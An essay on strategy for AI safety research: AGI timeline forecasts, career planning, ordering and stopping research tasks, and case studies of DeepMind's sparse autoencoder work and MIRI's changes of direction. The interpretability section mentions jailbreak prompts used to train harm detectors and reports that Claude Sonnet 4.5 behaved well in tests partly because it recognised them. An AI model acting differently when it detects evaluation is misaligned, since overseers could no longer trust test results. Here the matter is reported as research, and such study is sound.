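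Then METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Kokotajlo's version of their model had given that less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Their simple extrapolations now put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

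In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. From data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, he finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than these forecasts imply. Inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* predicted. The two sides may partly be describing different companies, since Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has released less detail, while an estimate about Anthropic was the biggest single influence on the November forecast.

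Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AGI in two to three years, according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). The median forecast from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute is 2050, as Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. That median assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Together, the 2050 median and the 80% estimate suggest roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

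In July 2026, Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, listed dates four years apart for a weaker and a stronger form of general AI. Ord gives his own forecast in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*.

| Forecaster in 2026 | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
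| Hassabis, October | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years |
| Metaculus, July | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Ord, March | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, April–May | AI that beats top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of a person | Median 2050 |

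A predicted date for AGI is of little use for planning without a definition of AGI. Lee notes that the *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining the term, so nobody will be able to say in a year's time whether it was right.

Recent results are evidence against the later dates. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, had underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it too. Todd, who sits on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, had been more optimistic than most, but still predicted that AI would solve only 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September. AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic,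 and developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Stretching Hassabis's forecast in the same proportion would give two to nine years, though Todd based this pattern on much shorter predictions.

However, most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. The panel defines AGI as able to do nearly every kind of office work well and fairly cheaply, and mathematics scores are weak evidence of that ability. A planner could reasonably put less weight on 2050 than the panel does without treating 2027 as settled. The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved by a year or more within three months, so a plan that works only if they are right could soon be out of date.

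### Ord's advice with less time left

The decade for which Ord recommended course setting and growth ended in 2024. His own median is now about 12 years away, compared with the 25 to 35 years he assumed in 2014, and a shorter horizon weakens the case for growth most. If an hour of movement building grows steadily into a hundred hours over 30 years, the growth rate is about 17% a year. At that rate, an hour becomes about six hours in 12 years and only 1.4 in two. Money grows even more slowly. At 3% a year after inflation, an investment gains 43% in 12 years and 6% in two.

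Self-improvement also loses value, because people have less time to use what they learn. Nearsightedness is less of a problem now that researchers can experiment on systems that resemble the dangerous ones, so specific research is more worthwhile than it was in 2014. Serial depth is a reason to start long chains of work immediately, but only chains that can finish in time. The value of course setting depends on where people start. As the search model shows, a researcher with no useful direction should spend a larger share of a short period looking for one.

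In *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, Ord argues that because experts disagree so much, anyone making plans should take the whole range of dates seriously, rather than replace his old horizon with a single shorter one. Even Kokotajlo had a broad range at the time. His forecast for AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaked in 2028 and had a median of 2030, but its 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. He gave a 28% chance of it arriving during the current US presidential term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for later ones. Planning only for the most likely term would ignore the other 65% of the probability.

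Ord warns against two ways of mishandling this uncertainty. Some people pick whichever credible date suits them, like a mayor who hears that a volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Others wait for the uncertainty to clear, but it probably won't clear until the event is very close.

Ord then applies his probabilities to projects that take years to pay off. A book needs about five years to have a real effect, counting the time to plan, write and publish it and find readers. He thinks there is about a one in five chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. More generally, a project with a chance p of finishing in time has to be 1/p times as valuable as a quick alternative to match it, which is 1.25 times on Ord's numbers. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will arrive first would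 need the book to be five times as valuable.

Ord also takes into account that AI safety and governance are more neglected now than they will be later, which makes direct work worth more today. Even so, he guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it in about half of cases. His examples include founding a field or an organisation, completing a PhD, making a major career change and rising through a government.

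Ord's examples turned out well. In 2009 he helped launch Giving What We Can, which asks people to give part of their income to effective charities, and it now has more than 10,000 members. About ten years ago, Allan Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, which now employs hundreds of people. Ord nearly didn't write his book *The Precipice* because he thought AGI might come too soon, but many people working on the largest risks have since told him that it inspired them. These cases show that long projects can succeed, but not how often they do, because most people have never heard of the organisations that failed.

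Nearsightedness also becomes a problem again if timelines are longer. Nine years before Ord wrote the essay, there were no large language models. By 2035, other companies may lead the field, China may make its own advanced chips, and high unemployment may have made strict regulation popular. Ord therefore advises people planning for later dates to rely less on the details of today's world and consider approaches that wouldn't work today. In his interview with Wiblin, he says there is no point in trying to build a European alternative to American AI if AI is two years away, but that it could be the most important thing to do if AI is ten years away.

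### Planning for short timelines or spreading people out

A reader who replied to *Broad Timelines* agreed that forecasts should be broad but thought most people should still focus on the early dates. This reader gave about a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development within two and a half years, and 50% within five. The argument depends less on those odds than on leverage, the difference someone's work can make if a given scenario comes true. Fewer people are working on the problem now, and if AI arrives early, the world will have changed less and the danger will be greater. People may also think more clearly about concrete, nearby events. Work for short timelines usually remains useful if AI comes later, while work for long timelines seems to carry over less well if AI comes early.

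*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* reaches a more mixed answer after comparing worlds in which AI fully automates its own research and development in 2027, 2035 or 2045. A longer wait gives the field more time to gather money, researchers and knowledge, but it also gives governments more time to deal with the problem without the field's help. The note estimates that, if humanity avoided an AI takeover, the future would be worth 30–50% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because a sudden arrival in 2027 would make it easier for a few people to seize power.

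If both dates are equally likely, a researcher should therefore prefer the 2027 case only if she could reduce the risk of takeover about 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in that case as in the 2035 case. The note calls this plausible for researchers and policymakers who already know the field and can start today. It advises funders to plan for dates closer to 2035, because large sums are hard to spend well quickly. It tentatively recommends dates like 2045 to people trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover. It describes itself as a rough research note and says that some of its inputs are guesses.

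Ord told Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, that advice to work only on projects that produce results within a year or two goes too far, though he agrees that work on short timelines has special advantages and thinks governments still do too little of it. The chance that AI comes before a five-year project is finished might cut the project's expected value by a fifth or even a half, but a project that would otherwise have ten times the impact of a quick one would still easily beat it. He also thinks people give too much weight to regret. Someone who spends years on a project that AI makes obsolete may feel like a "chump" but may still have made the best choice given what she knew.

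His solution is a portfolio, in which the field should make sure somebody is working on each plausible timeframe, but no individual has to prepare for all of them. This works because each extra person on a timeframe usually adds less than the one before. For example, suppose AI has a 50% chance of arriving early, 30% in the middle and 20% late, and the value of work on each timeframe grows with the square root of the number of people who prepared for it. The best split assigns people in proportion to the square of each timeframe's probability, or about 66%, 24% and 10%. This produces 23% more expected value than having everyone prepare for early arrival.

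But if the same work is worth three times as much in the early scenario, the best split puts nearly 95% of people there, and spreading people out adds only 3%. The dispute is therefore largely about the size of the leverage, which nobody has measured. The square root is also an assumption, and if some projects need a minimum number of people to make any progress, a few researchers scattered across the late scenario might achieve nothing.

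People also disagree about how well the field already hedges. Ord believes that AI safety professionals hedge strongly against AI arriving early and may even be betting on it. Another reader of his essay thinks they hedge badly, because the field puts too much into solving alignment and too little into gaining more time, and because research on other problems rarely explains how anyone would solve them if AI came soon. A short project can meet Ord's standard and still fall short of this reader's, because it may still depend on a slow institution acting on the result.

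### Students, engineers and established researchers

Career advice has moved both towards and away from urgency since 2025. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on using their careers to do good, announced in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (April 2025) that it would concentrate on helping AGI go well. It suggested that people in any cause consider plans that would produce results sooner, though it still did not think everyone should work on AI. In May 2026, its *Benjamin Todd on why we’re updating our career advice* set out three scenarios, ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. Todd argued that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline, and that a new graduate and a senior government official are in very different positions to make a difference.

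A student usually has neither a good direction nor the skills to follow one. Suppose that τ years of training would make her k times as productive. If she has T years in total, training first produces more work as long as k(T − τ) > T, or

T > kτ/(k − 1)

A one-year course that doubles a researcher's output is worthwhile if she has more than two years left to work, counting the course. A five-year PhD that triples her output is worthwhile if she has more than seven and a half years left, counting the PhD. The PhD's threshold would be lower if she did useful research during it, as many students do.

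The PhD can be the better choice even if her average forecast is below that threshold, so comparing the two isn't enough. Suppose she thinks AI is equally likely to arrive in two years or in 12, for an average of seven. Starting work now gives her two or 12 years of output, which also averages seven. The PhD gives her nothing if AI comes early and 21 years' worth of output if it comes late, for an average of 10.5. The PhD is the better choice as long as the later date has more than an 18% chance. If a year of work is worth three times as much when AI comes early, the later date needs more than a 40% chance.

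The tripling is an invented figure, and a student who expects a smaller gain has less reason to enrol. A supervisor who lets her change topics would make the PhD less risky, because she wouldn't have to commit to a direction for five years up front. Before applying, she could spend a few months on short projects in different areas. These build skills and help her find out which direction suits her, so a student loses less by exploring than the search model implies.

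A mid-career engineer has useful skills and can adopt a direction other people have found. If she joins a team whose direction has a quality of 0.7, she moves from 0 to 0.7 without years of searching, which makes direct work attractive even on short timelines. She mainly has to search for a team. She can do much of this while keeping her present job, and can ask each team which decisions its work has changed. If six months of retraining would triple her usefulness to the team, it is worthwhile as long as she has more than nine months in total. Moving into a field where she would need years to become useful, such as government policy, is more like the student's PhD, and makes sense mainly if she assigns substantial probability to later dates.

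The engineer also inherits the team's mistakes. A confident, well-funded team may be failing in ways that are hard to see. If many engineers choose teams for the same reasons, they will probably all prepare for the same scenario. Todd's advice and Ord's portfolio both suggest considering which scenario has too few people with her skills, as well as which is most likely.

Established researchers have the best case for continuing with direct work. They know the field and can start immediately, so the research note on leverage recommends that they focus on early dates. Ord told Wiblin that people who can achieve something now should keep at it, but that those with a rare chance to build an institution or gain influence over a decade shouldn't give it up just because AI might arrive first. An established researcher who could found a new field may therefore have more reason than a less experienced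 colleague to take on a slow project, even though she could also do more in the next year.

The researcher's main risk is overrating the direction she has already chosen. Suppose she has two years left, rates its quality at 0.7, and carries on without searching. If the true quality is 0.2, her work has a value of 0.4, about half of what she could have achieved by searching for nearly eight months first. If the true quality is 0.7 and she spends those eight months searching, she loses only 18%. In this example, a researcher who can't tell which figure is right should search first, even with only two years left.

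## Testing a direction early and changing course

A researcher learns some things about a direction only by working on it, however long she searches beforehand. How soon she learns them depends largely on which part of the project she does first. Many people begin with the part they already know how to do and find out much later that another part was impossible.

### Which part to do first

In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt describes how he used to finish the easy parts of a project first, then reach the hard part and meet an obstacle that made him scrap the whole plan. For instance, he might spend a while making sure that an algorithm had the statistical properties he wanted, then realise that it was too inflexible for realistic uses. Most of the easy work was wasted because the new plan needed different parts.

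He now starts with whichever part will let him learn the most, per unit of time, about whether the project will fail. This isn't always the hardest part. Someone who has done many long, tricky calculations will almost certainly succeed at another similar one, so she learns little by finishing it. She would learn more from a quick experiment of an unfamiliar kind.

A researcher can decide which task to do first by comparing the time she can expect to save with each order. Suppose a project needs both an easy task, which takes 30 minutes and works 90% of the time, and a hard task, which takes four hours and works 40% of the time. If she starts with the easy task, there is a 10% chance that it fails and she avoids spending four hours on the hard one, an expected saving of 24 minutes. If she starts with the hard task, there is a 60% chance that it fails and she avoids the 30-minute task, an expected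 saving of 18 minutes. She should therefore do the easy task first. If the hard task took only two hours, starting with the easy task would save 12 minutes on average, less than the 18 minutes from starting with the hard task, so she should do the hard task first.

Smirnov, Tsetlin and Zorc (2026), in *Moonshots, Monkeys, and Pedestals*, a preliminary paper, give the general rule for parts that a researcher can attempt only once. Let parts A and B cost c₁ and c₂ and succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂. Starting with A costs c₁ + p₁c₂ on average, because she pays for B only if A succeeds. Starting with B costs c₂ + p₂c₁. A should come first if its total is lower, which rearranges to

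(1 − p₁)/c₁ > (1 − p₂)/c₂

When a project needs every part to work, a researcher should start with the part that has the highest probability of failure per week of work. If part A takes 4 weeks and succeeds 30% of the time, and part B takes 8 weeks and succeeds 90% of the time, the ratios are 0.175 for A and 0.0125 for B. Starting with A takes 4 + 0.3 × 8 = 6.4 weeks in expectation, and starting with B takes 8 + 0.9 × 4 = 11.6. The project is equally likely to succeed in either order, but starting with A saves 5.2 weeks on average because she stops sooner when the project is going to fail.

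If the parts are independent, the researcher can put a longer list in order by calculating one ratio for each part and sorting by it. This works because the same inequality determines whether to swap any two neighbouring parts. She doesn't have to compare all the possible orders, which Steinhardt worried would become unmanageable with more parts, since ten parts can go in 3,628,800 orders.

His own solution was to measure a failure rate. This assumes that a problem can come to light at any moment during a task, instead of only at the end. If the chance of hitting one is the same in every minute, a task that takes time T and succeeds with probability p has a failure rate of

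λ = ln(1/p)/T

For the two tasks above, the rate is 0.21 per hour for the easy task and 0.23 for the hard one, so the hard task should now come first. The methods give different orders because the choice is nearly even. If failures appear only at the end, starting with the easy task takes 246 minutes on average, and starting with the hard task takes 252.

Steinhardt says his probabilities are rough guesses, which he sorts into broad groups. His estimates of how long a task will take are better. After he practised by keeping a daily log, they were off by about 30% on average. Errors of that size can't change the order in the example with 4 and 8 weeks, where one ratio is 14 times the other. As evidence for the method, he reports that he made little progress for over a year before adopting it and then finished a project about every four months. He also made other changes at the time, so nobody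 can tell how much of the improvement came from the ordering.

The team building a benchmark for hidden failures can apply the rule to the guesses in its theory of change. The times here are invented, like the probabilities:

| Part | Chance of success | Weeks to find out | Failure probability per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask developers whether a bad score would change a release | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
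| Run a small pilot to see whether scores predict real use | 0.3 | 6 | 0.12 |
| Build the full benchmark | 0.9 | 26 | 0.004 |

In this order, the team will spend 4.8 weeks on average before it either finishes or gives up, compared with nearly 32 in the reverse order. A team of programmers would probably still choose the reverse order, partly because it likes programming. Avoidance may be another reason. In the discussion of *[Link] Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, one reader of Steinhardt's method thinks that even smart people avoid, without quite noticing, anything that could show them they are doing the wrong thing.

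### Testing a part without finishing it

Steinhardt estimates that sorting tasks by failure rate makes research two or three times as efficient. He thinks researchers can gain much more by quickly testing each part of a project before completing any of them, which he calls de-risking. For example, before building a large dataset and training a model on it, a researcher can download a few thousand examples, read some of them and calculate a few statistics. She could find out within a day or two that the data is unsuitable.

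Another quick test is to replace a component that is difficult to build with a temporary version that uses information the real system won't have. The result is an upper limit on how well the finished system could do. For example, the benchmark team could have people read through the agents' work and mark every hidden failure by hand before it writes a program to detect them. If even the hand-marked scores don't predict what agents do in real use, no detection program will make the benchmark work. This test helps only if the team is fairly sure it can build the component it replaces, because the test doesn't show whether that component can be built.

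A baseline is the score that a simple or ready-made method achieves, and complicated methods often fail to beat it. In mathematics, the equivalent quick tests are to look for a counterexample before attempting a proof, or to run a simulation to see whether the claim is true.

One failed test is usually weak evidence against a whole approach. An approach with three steps and ten ways to do each has 1,000 versions, so testing one covers 0.1% of them. Steinhardt therefore asks why something failed, hoping to rule out every version with the same fault. He once spent months on different approaches before noticing that they were all failing for the same reason, though he had enough data to see this after a couple of weeks. He doesn't treat losing enthusiasm for an approach as ruling it out. When he feels pessimistic about an idea, he tries to prove that it can't work, and if he can't prove it,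 he often becomes more optimistic.

### When a part can be tried again

Researchers can usually try again after a failed attempt, a possibility the one-shot rule leaves out. Smirnov and colleagues study this case, and take their title from advice by Astro Teller of Google X. Teller says that someone who has to teach a monkey to recite Shakespeare while standing on a pedestal should start by training the monkey, because the pedestal is useless if the monkey can't learn to recite.

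In their model, each part is possible with some probability p. If it is possible, the breakthrough comes at a constant rate λ while someone works on it; otherwise it never comes. Each week of work without a breakthrough therefore lowers the probability that the part is possible. If p starts at 50% and a breakthrough on a possible part takes a month on average, three months of work without one lower p to about 5%.

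Under these assumptions, the researcher should stay with one part until she succeeds or abandons the whole project, rather than switch parts after a spell of failure. She started with a doubtful part to find out with little effort whether the project is doomed, and failure makes that part more doubtful. Switching can make sense if she knows that every part is possible but not how long each will take. She might then try one part briefly and move to another if the first is slow, in the hope that at least one is quick enough to make the project worthwhile.

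The best starting point can change too. Suppose the monkey has a 20% chance of being teachable and would take ten weeks on average, while the pedestal has a 95% chance of being buildable and would take one. With a single attempt at each, the ratios are 0.08 and 0.05, so she should start with the monkey, as Teller says. But if the reward is so large that she would persist for 50 weeks with the monkey and five with the pedestal before giving up, starting with the monkey takes about 42 weeks on average and starting with the pedestal about 41. The gain comes from the 4% of cases in which neither is possible, where she gives up after five weeks instead of 50.

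Smirnov and colleagues prove that, for very large rewards, she should always start with the part that would be quickest if it is possible at all, and consider how likely each part is to be possible only when there is a tie. If the pedestal is certain to work, the monkey still comes first, because she would learn nothing from trying the pedestal.

The model behind this rule has no deadline, so the rule may not hold for safety researchers, even though preventing a catastrophe is an enormous reward. If advanced AI left the researcher only 15 weeks for the monkey, starting with the monkey would again be slightly better. In both versions of the example, the order changes the total by less than two weeks, so she has little reason to agonise over it. Choosing the right order saves much more time in cases like the benchmark, where one part is both doubtful and quick to test.

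### Deciding in advance when to stop

Someone who has spent months on a project can nearly always think of one more thing to try. The decision to continue or stop will be fairer if she chooses before starting what result would end the project, when to check for it, and who will decide.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team says it aims to know within two weeks whether an exploratory direction shows promise. At the end of the two weeks, the researchers look for an objective task on which their idea makes a difference, ideally with help from someone outside the project. If they can't find one, they may continue for one more fixed period before dropping the idea.

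Two weeks would be absurd for some projects. Smirnov and colleagues' model gives a way to think about the right length when only one part remains. If success is worth R and each month of work costs c, the researcher should stop once the chance of a breakthrough in the next month, multiplied by R, no longer covers c. Starting from a probability p that the part is possible, that happens after

T = (1/λ) × ln[p(Rλ − c)/((1 − p)c)]

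Suppose a researcher is working on a part of her project that has a 50% chance of being possible and, if it is possible, would take two months on average. Success would be worth 20 months of work. She should stop after 4.4 months without a breakthrough, when the chance that the part is possible has fallen to 10%. If the chance had been 20% at the start, she should stop after 1.6 months. Making success ten times as valuable only extends the 4.4-month limit to 9.2 months. A researcher can therefore set a useful limit even if she can't estimate her project's importance to within a factor of ten, and the thought that it might be hugely important is a poor reason to continue indefinitely.

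The benchmark team might commit in writing to interview, by 1 March, ten people who take part in release decisions, and to stop if none of them can describe a score that would delay a release. Someone outside the team would read the answers, since the programmers will be tempted to count "we would certainly look at it" as a yes. The rule could still end a good project by bad luck. If one in five such people would act on a bad score, there is an 11% chance that ten interviews would include none of them. With 20 interviews, the chance is about 1%.

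### Leaving too soon

A sound research direction that progresses slowly can look just like a bad one. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone who doesn't know whether her approach is valid or how hard the problem is, so a lack of progress could mean either that the approach is invalid or that the problem is hard.

Early failure is weaker evidence against an approach when the problem is hard. Suppose that an approach has a 50% chance of being valid, and that a valid approach takes an average of one month to succeed if the problem is easy and five months if it is hard. After two months of failure, the chance that the approach is valid is 12% if the problem is easy and 40% if it is hard. A researcher who initially thought easy and hard equally likely should now put the chance at 29%. If she then spends two months on a second approach and fails again, her estimate for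 the first should rise slightly, to 31%, because the second failure suggests that the problem is hard.

In Wu's model, someone who doesn't know how hard a problem is does best by alternating between trying new approaches and going back to abandoned ones. If she knew how hard it was, she would never go back. As failures add up, she should also give each approach more time before looking for a new one. A researcher who follows a stopping rule should therefore write down why she stopped and what would bring her back. But Wu also finds that an entrepreneur who depends on an investor tends to spend longer on each approach than is best for the project, and to change course too rarely.

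The two-week rule has critics for the same reason. Jack Lindsey, who leads a small interpretability team at Anthropic, says he finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not for guiding the research. Researchers he supervised spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is before they found a direction in the model's activity that seemed to represent it. They might have found nothing if they had insisted on a measurable task from the start. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* accepts this argument for people with excellent judgement and early access to new models, who are likely to stumble on something interesting. It also allows a researcher to give up an approach after two weeks and try another on the same problem.

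Soares thinks some conceptual work needs 25 years of serial time. A two-week test could not show whether such work will succeed, but the people doing it could still set a date by which their concepts should explain something that earlier ones could not.

### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

The DeepMind team developed its rule after changing direction itself. When a language model reads text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number seldom corresponds to one idea. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to rebuild this list by combining a few items from a very large dictionary. Researchers hoped that each item, called a latent, would match one recognisable concept, so that they could tell which concepts a model was using.

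The team spent much of 2024 on this method. It judged progress by how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt the activations and how few latents it used. But nobody had a list of a model's true concepts to compare with the latents, or knew how much error was acceptable. So the team chose a practical test of whether the method was already useful for something, reasoning that it should be if it was going to help with ambitious tasks later.

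The task was to detect when a user wants help with something harmful, including when the request is disguised in an unfamiliar way. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who reported the results in March 2025, expected sparse autoencoders to have an advantage because they thought a detector built from a few meaningful concepts would be less likely to rely on accidental features of its training examples.

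They used a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's open model Gemma 2 and trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, such as instructions to play a character without scruples. Some harmless prompts contained harmful-looking text but only asked the model to count the words in it. For the main test, they used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and harmless tasks that were not in the training data.

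The baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Smith and colleagues scored it by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones.

Detectors built from a single latent could not fit even the training examples. Combinations of about 20 latents did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

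Another experiment suggested that this happened because the autoencoder was discarding information the detector needed. The team trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations instead of the originals. The probe's AUROC barely changed on familiar prompts but was 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, where it would rank about one pair of prompts in 20 the wrong way round, instead of one in 1,000.

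The method did help in one way. Early on, the team used an autoencoder to discover that one of the best "harm" detectors was really detecting question marks, because only the harmless training prompts contained questions. Correcting the data also helped the linear probe, so the comparison between them was a little unfair to the autoencoders.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, and found that simple methods could spot such flaws in data about as well as sparse autoencoders could. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they say they were "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a strong baseline. Their study is not fully independent of the DeepMind team's, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads that team, worked on both.

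Smith and colleagues called their own result disheartening but not enough on its own to justify a change of direction. They also considered other groups' failures to beat baselines when using sparse autoencoders to remove knowledge from models or steer their behaviour, known defects in the dictionaries that the autoencoders learn, and the shortage of convincing successes. They argued that if sparse autoencoders were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they outperform other methods. The team stopped prioritising basic research on sparse autoencoders and guessed that the whole field had invested too much in them.

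Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thinks the experiment instead tested whether detectors work better when they depend on a few concepts, and that its failure should lower people's hopes for interpretability on such tasks in general. He thinks even a perfect autoencoder, which split a model's activity into clear concepts and missed nothing, might not produce detectors that cope better with unfamiliar prompts. He sees more promise where researchers know that a model relies on the wrong cue but have no data that separates that cue from the right one. Without such data, his group had used sparse autoencoders to stop a classifier from inferring people's jobs from their gender, though he conceded that deleting gendered words also worked well.

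Another reader pointed out that a linear probe is almost the ideal tool for finding a concept that people have already defined. The model may use a slightly different concept of harm, and an autoencoder could have found that one. A fairer test would be to predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse. Smith and colleagues had raised a similar possibility. But a tool that finds only the model's own concepts is still less useful for catching harmful requests if those concepts differ from the ones safety researchers care about.

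Later work supports the team's complaint about its old measure of progress. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. A researcher who measured only how well they reconstructed the data would have thought they were working.

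When Wiblin interviewed Nanda in July 2025, Nanda had given up hope of fully reverse-engineering AI models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made this the team's policy on 1 December. Each project now needs a "North Star", a goal that would help AGI go well, and a proxy task that measures progress towards it on today's models. Researchers try the simplest methods first. The team judged that in the first six months after sparse autoencoders became popular, it had learned little about whether they would be useful, and that it would have progressed faster with proxy tasks from the start. By Steinhardt's rule, the team should have compared them with a linear probe near the beginning, since the comparison took little work and was quite likely to have a discouraging result.

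Its main example of the new approach is work by Lindsey's team on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests had dropped to 0% because it had become better at recognising tests. The researchers compared a single pair of prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that represented this awareness. When they subtracted that direction, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, despite the effort researchers had put into them.

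The team still uses sparse autoencoders to discover things nobody thought to look for, such as a model's internal signal for whether it knows facts about a person. It also kept its people and their skill at working with model internals. The cut came a few months after the team's main year of work on the method, and the team took about eight more months to write down what it would do instead.

Others kept to the larger goal. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published four days after the team's statement, argues that fully understanding a mechanism makes it far easier to find out what is going wrong. It points to steady progress in finding simpler circuits (the small parts of a network that carry out particular tasks) that faithfully explain what a model does. Goodfire, an interpretability company, explains in *On Optimism for Interpretability* that it also still aims at AI that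 people can understand and design deliberately, though it has a commercial interest in that view. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to judging interpretability methods on the same tasks as methods that ignore a model's insides. Interpretability methods require more resources, so under that comparison only work that raises a score will survive, whether or not it explains anything.

The sharpest criticism came from a commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, who doubted that anyone could have written a theory of change for Newton's or Darwin's work in advance. He complained that much of the field had stopped trying to solve alignment. Someone replied that most progress comes from modest steps, and that many researchers don't think preventing disaster requires a deep theory of intelligence.

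The DeepMind results can't settle that argument. They show that one tool did worse at detecting harmful requests than an alternative that takes little compute. Together with other groups' failures on other tasks, this is a strong reason to move people off the tool, but a much weaker reason to give up on understanding models completely. The team itself says that some researchers should keep trying.

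### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares and Yudkowsky work, had much less to measure. In 2017 it began a programme to find new foundations for AI, so that people could build systems they understood from the start instead of trying to align opaque neural networks. In 2018 it announced it would keep most of this research private by default, partly to avoid speeding up capabilities.

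In December 2020, MIRI announced in *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky still had enough hope in it to keep it as the institute's main effort. They had been the most excited about the idea, and it took them about three years to judge that progress was too slow. MIRI had no replacement ready, so its leaders went back to looking for one. The institute kept its older and more public research on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions.

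MIRI took another three years to settle on a new direction. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, put policy first, communication second and research third. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, and the public to understand why. Bourgon said MIRI had changed course because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and because the release of ChatGPT had made politicians and the public far more willing to discuss extinction. MIRI kept a smaller research programme, part of which now served its policy work, but its agent foundations researchers left later that year.

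It is hard to say whether MIRI left its 2017 programme at the right time. Its leaders dropped work they had been enthusiastic about and said publicly that they had failed, which few organisations do. But most of the work was private, so outsiders could not check it along the way. They still can't tell whether the idea was wrong or the problem was merely hard, and other researchers can't learn which attempts to avoid. The secrecy may have been justified if the results could have advanced AI capabilities.

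Success at MIRI's current aim would at least be easier to observe, since everyone would notice an international agreement to halt AI development. Until there is one, its staff have to rely on signs such as how many officials take the risk seriously. They could set a date now for deciding whether those signs show progress toward an agreement.

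## Growing an organisation and keeping its direction

Suppose the benchmark for hidden failures works, two developers have held back an agent because of it, and a funder offers the team enough money to grow from five people to thirty. The team should accept according to the formulas for impact, since more magnitude in a good direction does more good. But growth can also change the direction, because a year from now 25 of the 30 people doing the work would have had no part in choosing its aim.

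### How growth changes direction

The first five people on a safety project usually join because they care about the problem. The next 25 have to include people with scarce skills, such as running thousands of agents at once, and some will join for the pay or the engineering. They can change the project's direction even without opposing its aim. An engineer who can either make the tests run faster or find out whether the scores predict results in real use will probably choose the task she is better at, and after a few dozen such choices the team will be working on a different problem.

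If the team becomes a company, the profit-minded investors Petersson warns about will also have votes. Suppose every share carries one vote and the company sells 20% of itself in each funding round. The founders would hold 51% of the votes after three rounds and 41% after four, when the investors could outvote them.

Customers can have the same effect without votes. Petersson concedes that safety startups often have few potential customers. A company with three equally large customers could lose a third of its revenue by publishing an embarrassing result about one of them. Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety* makes the case for AI safety companies by comparing them with cybersecurity, a $300 billion industry that lets businesses innovate at scale because people trust their systems. The comparison is a good reason to expect a market for AI safety, but those customers would be paying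 for the confidence to release products, while the benchmark team set out to give developers reasons to hold some products back.

Growth also makes managers rely on numbers. The leader of a team of five can read everything her colleagues write, but the leader of thirty will be tempted to count tasks, papers and users. If she promotes people for adding tasks to a benchmark, it will soon have thousands. Few people will want to spend a year testing whether its scores predict performance in real use, because that work produces only one result, which might be disappointing.

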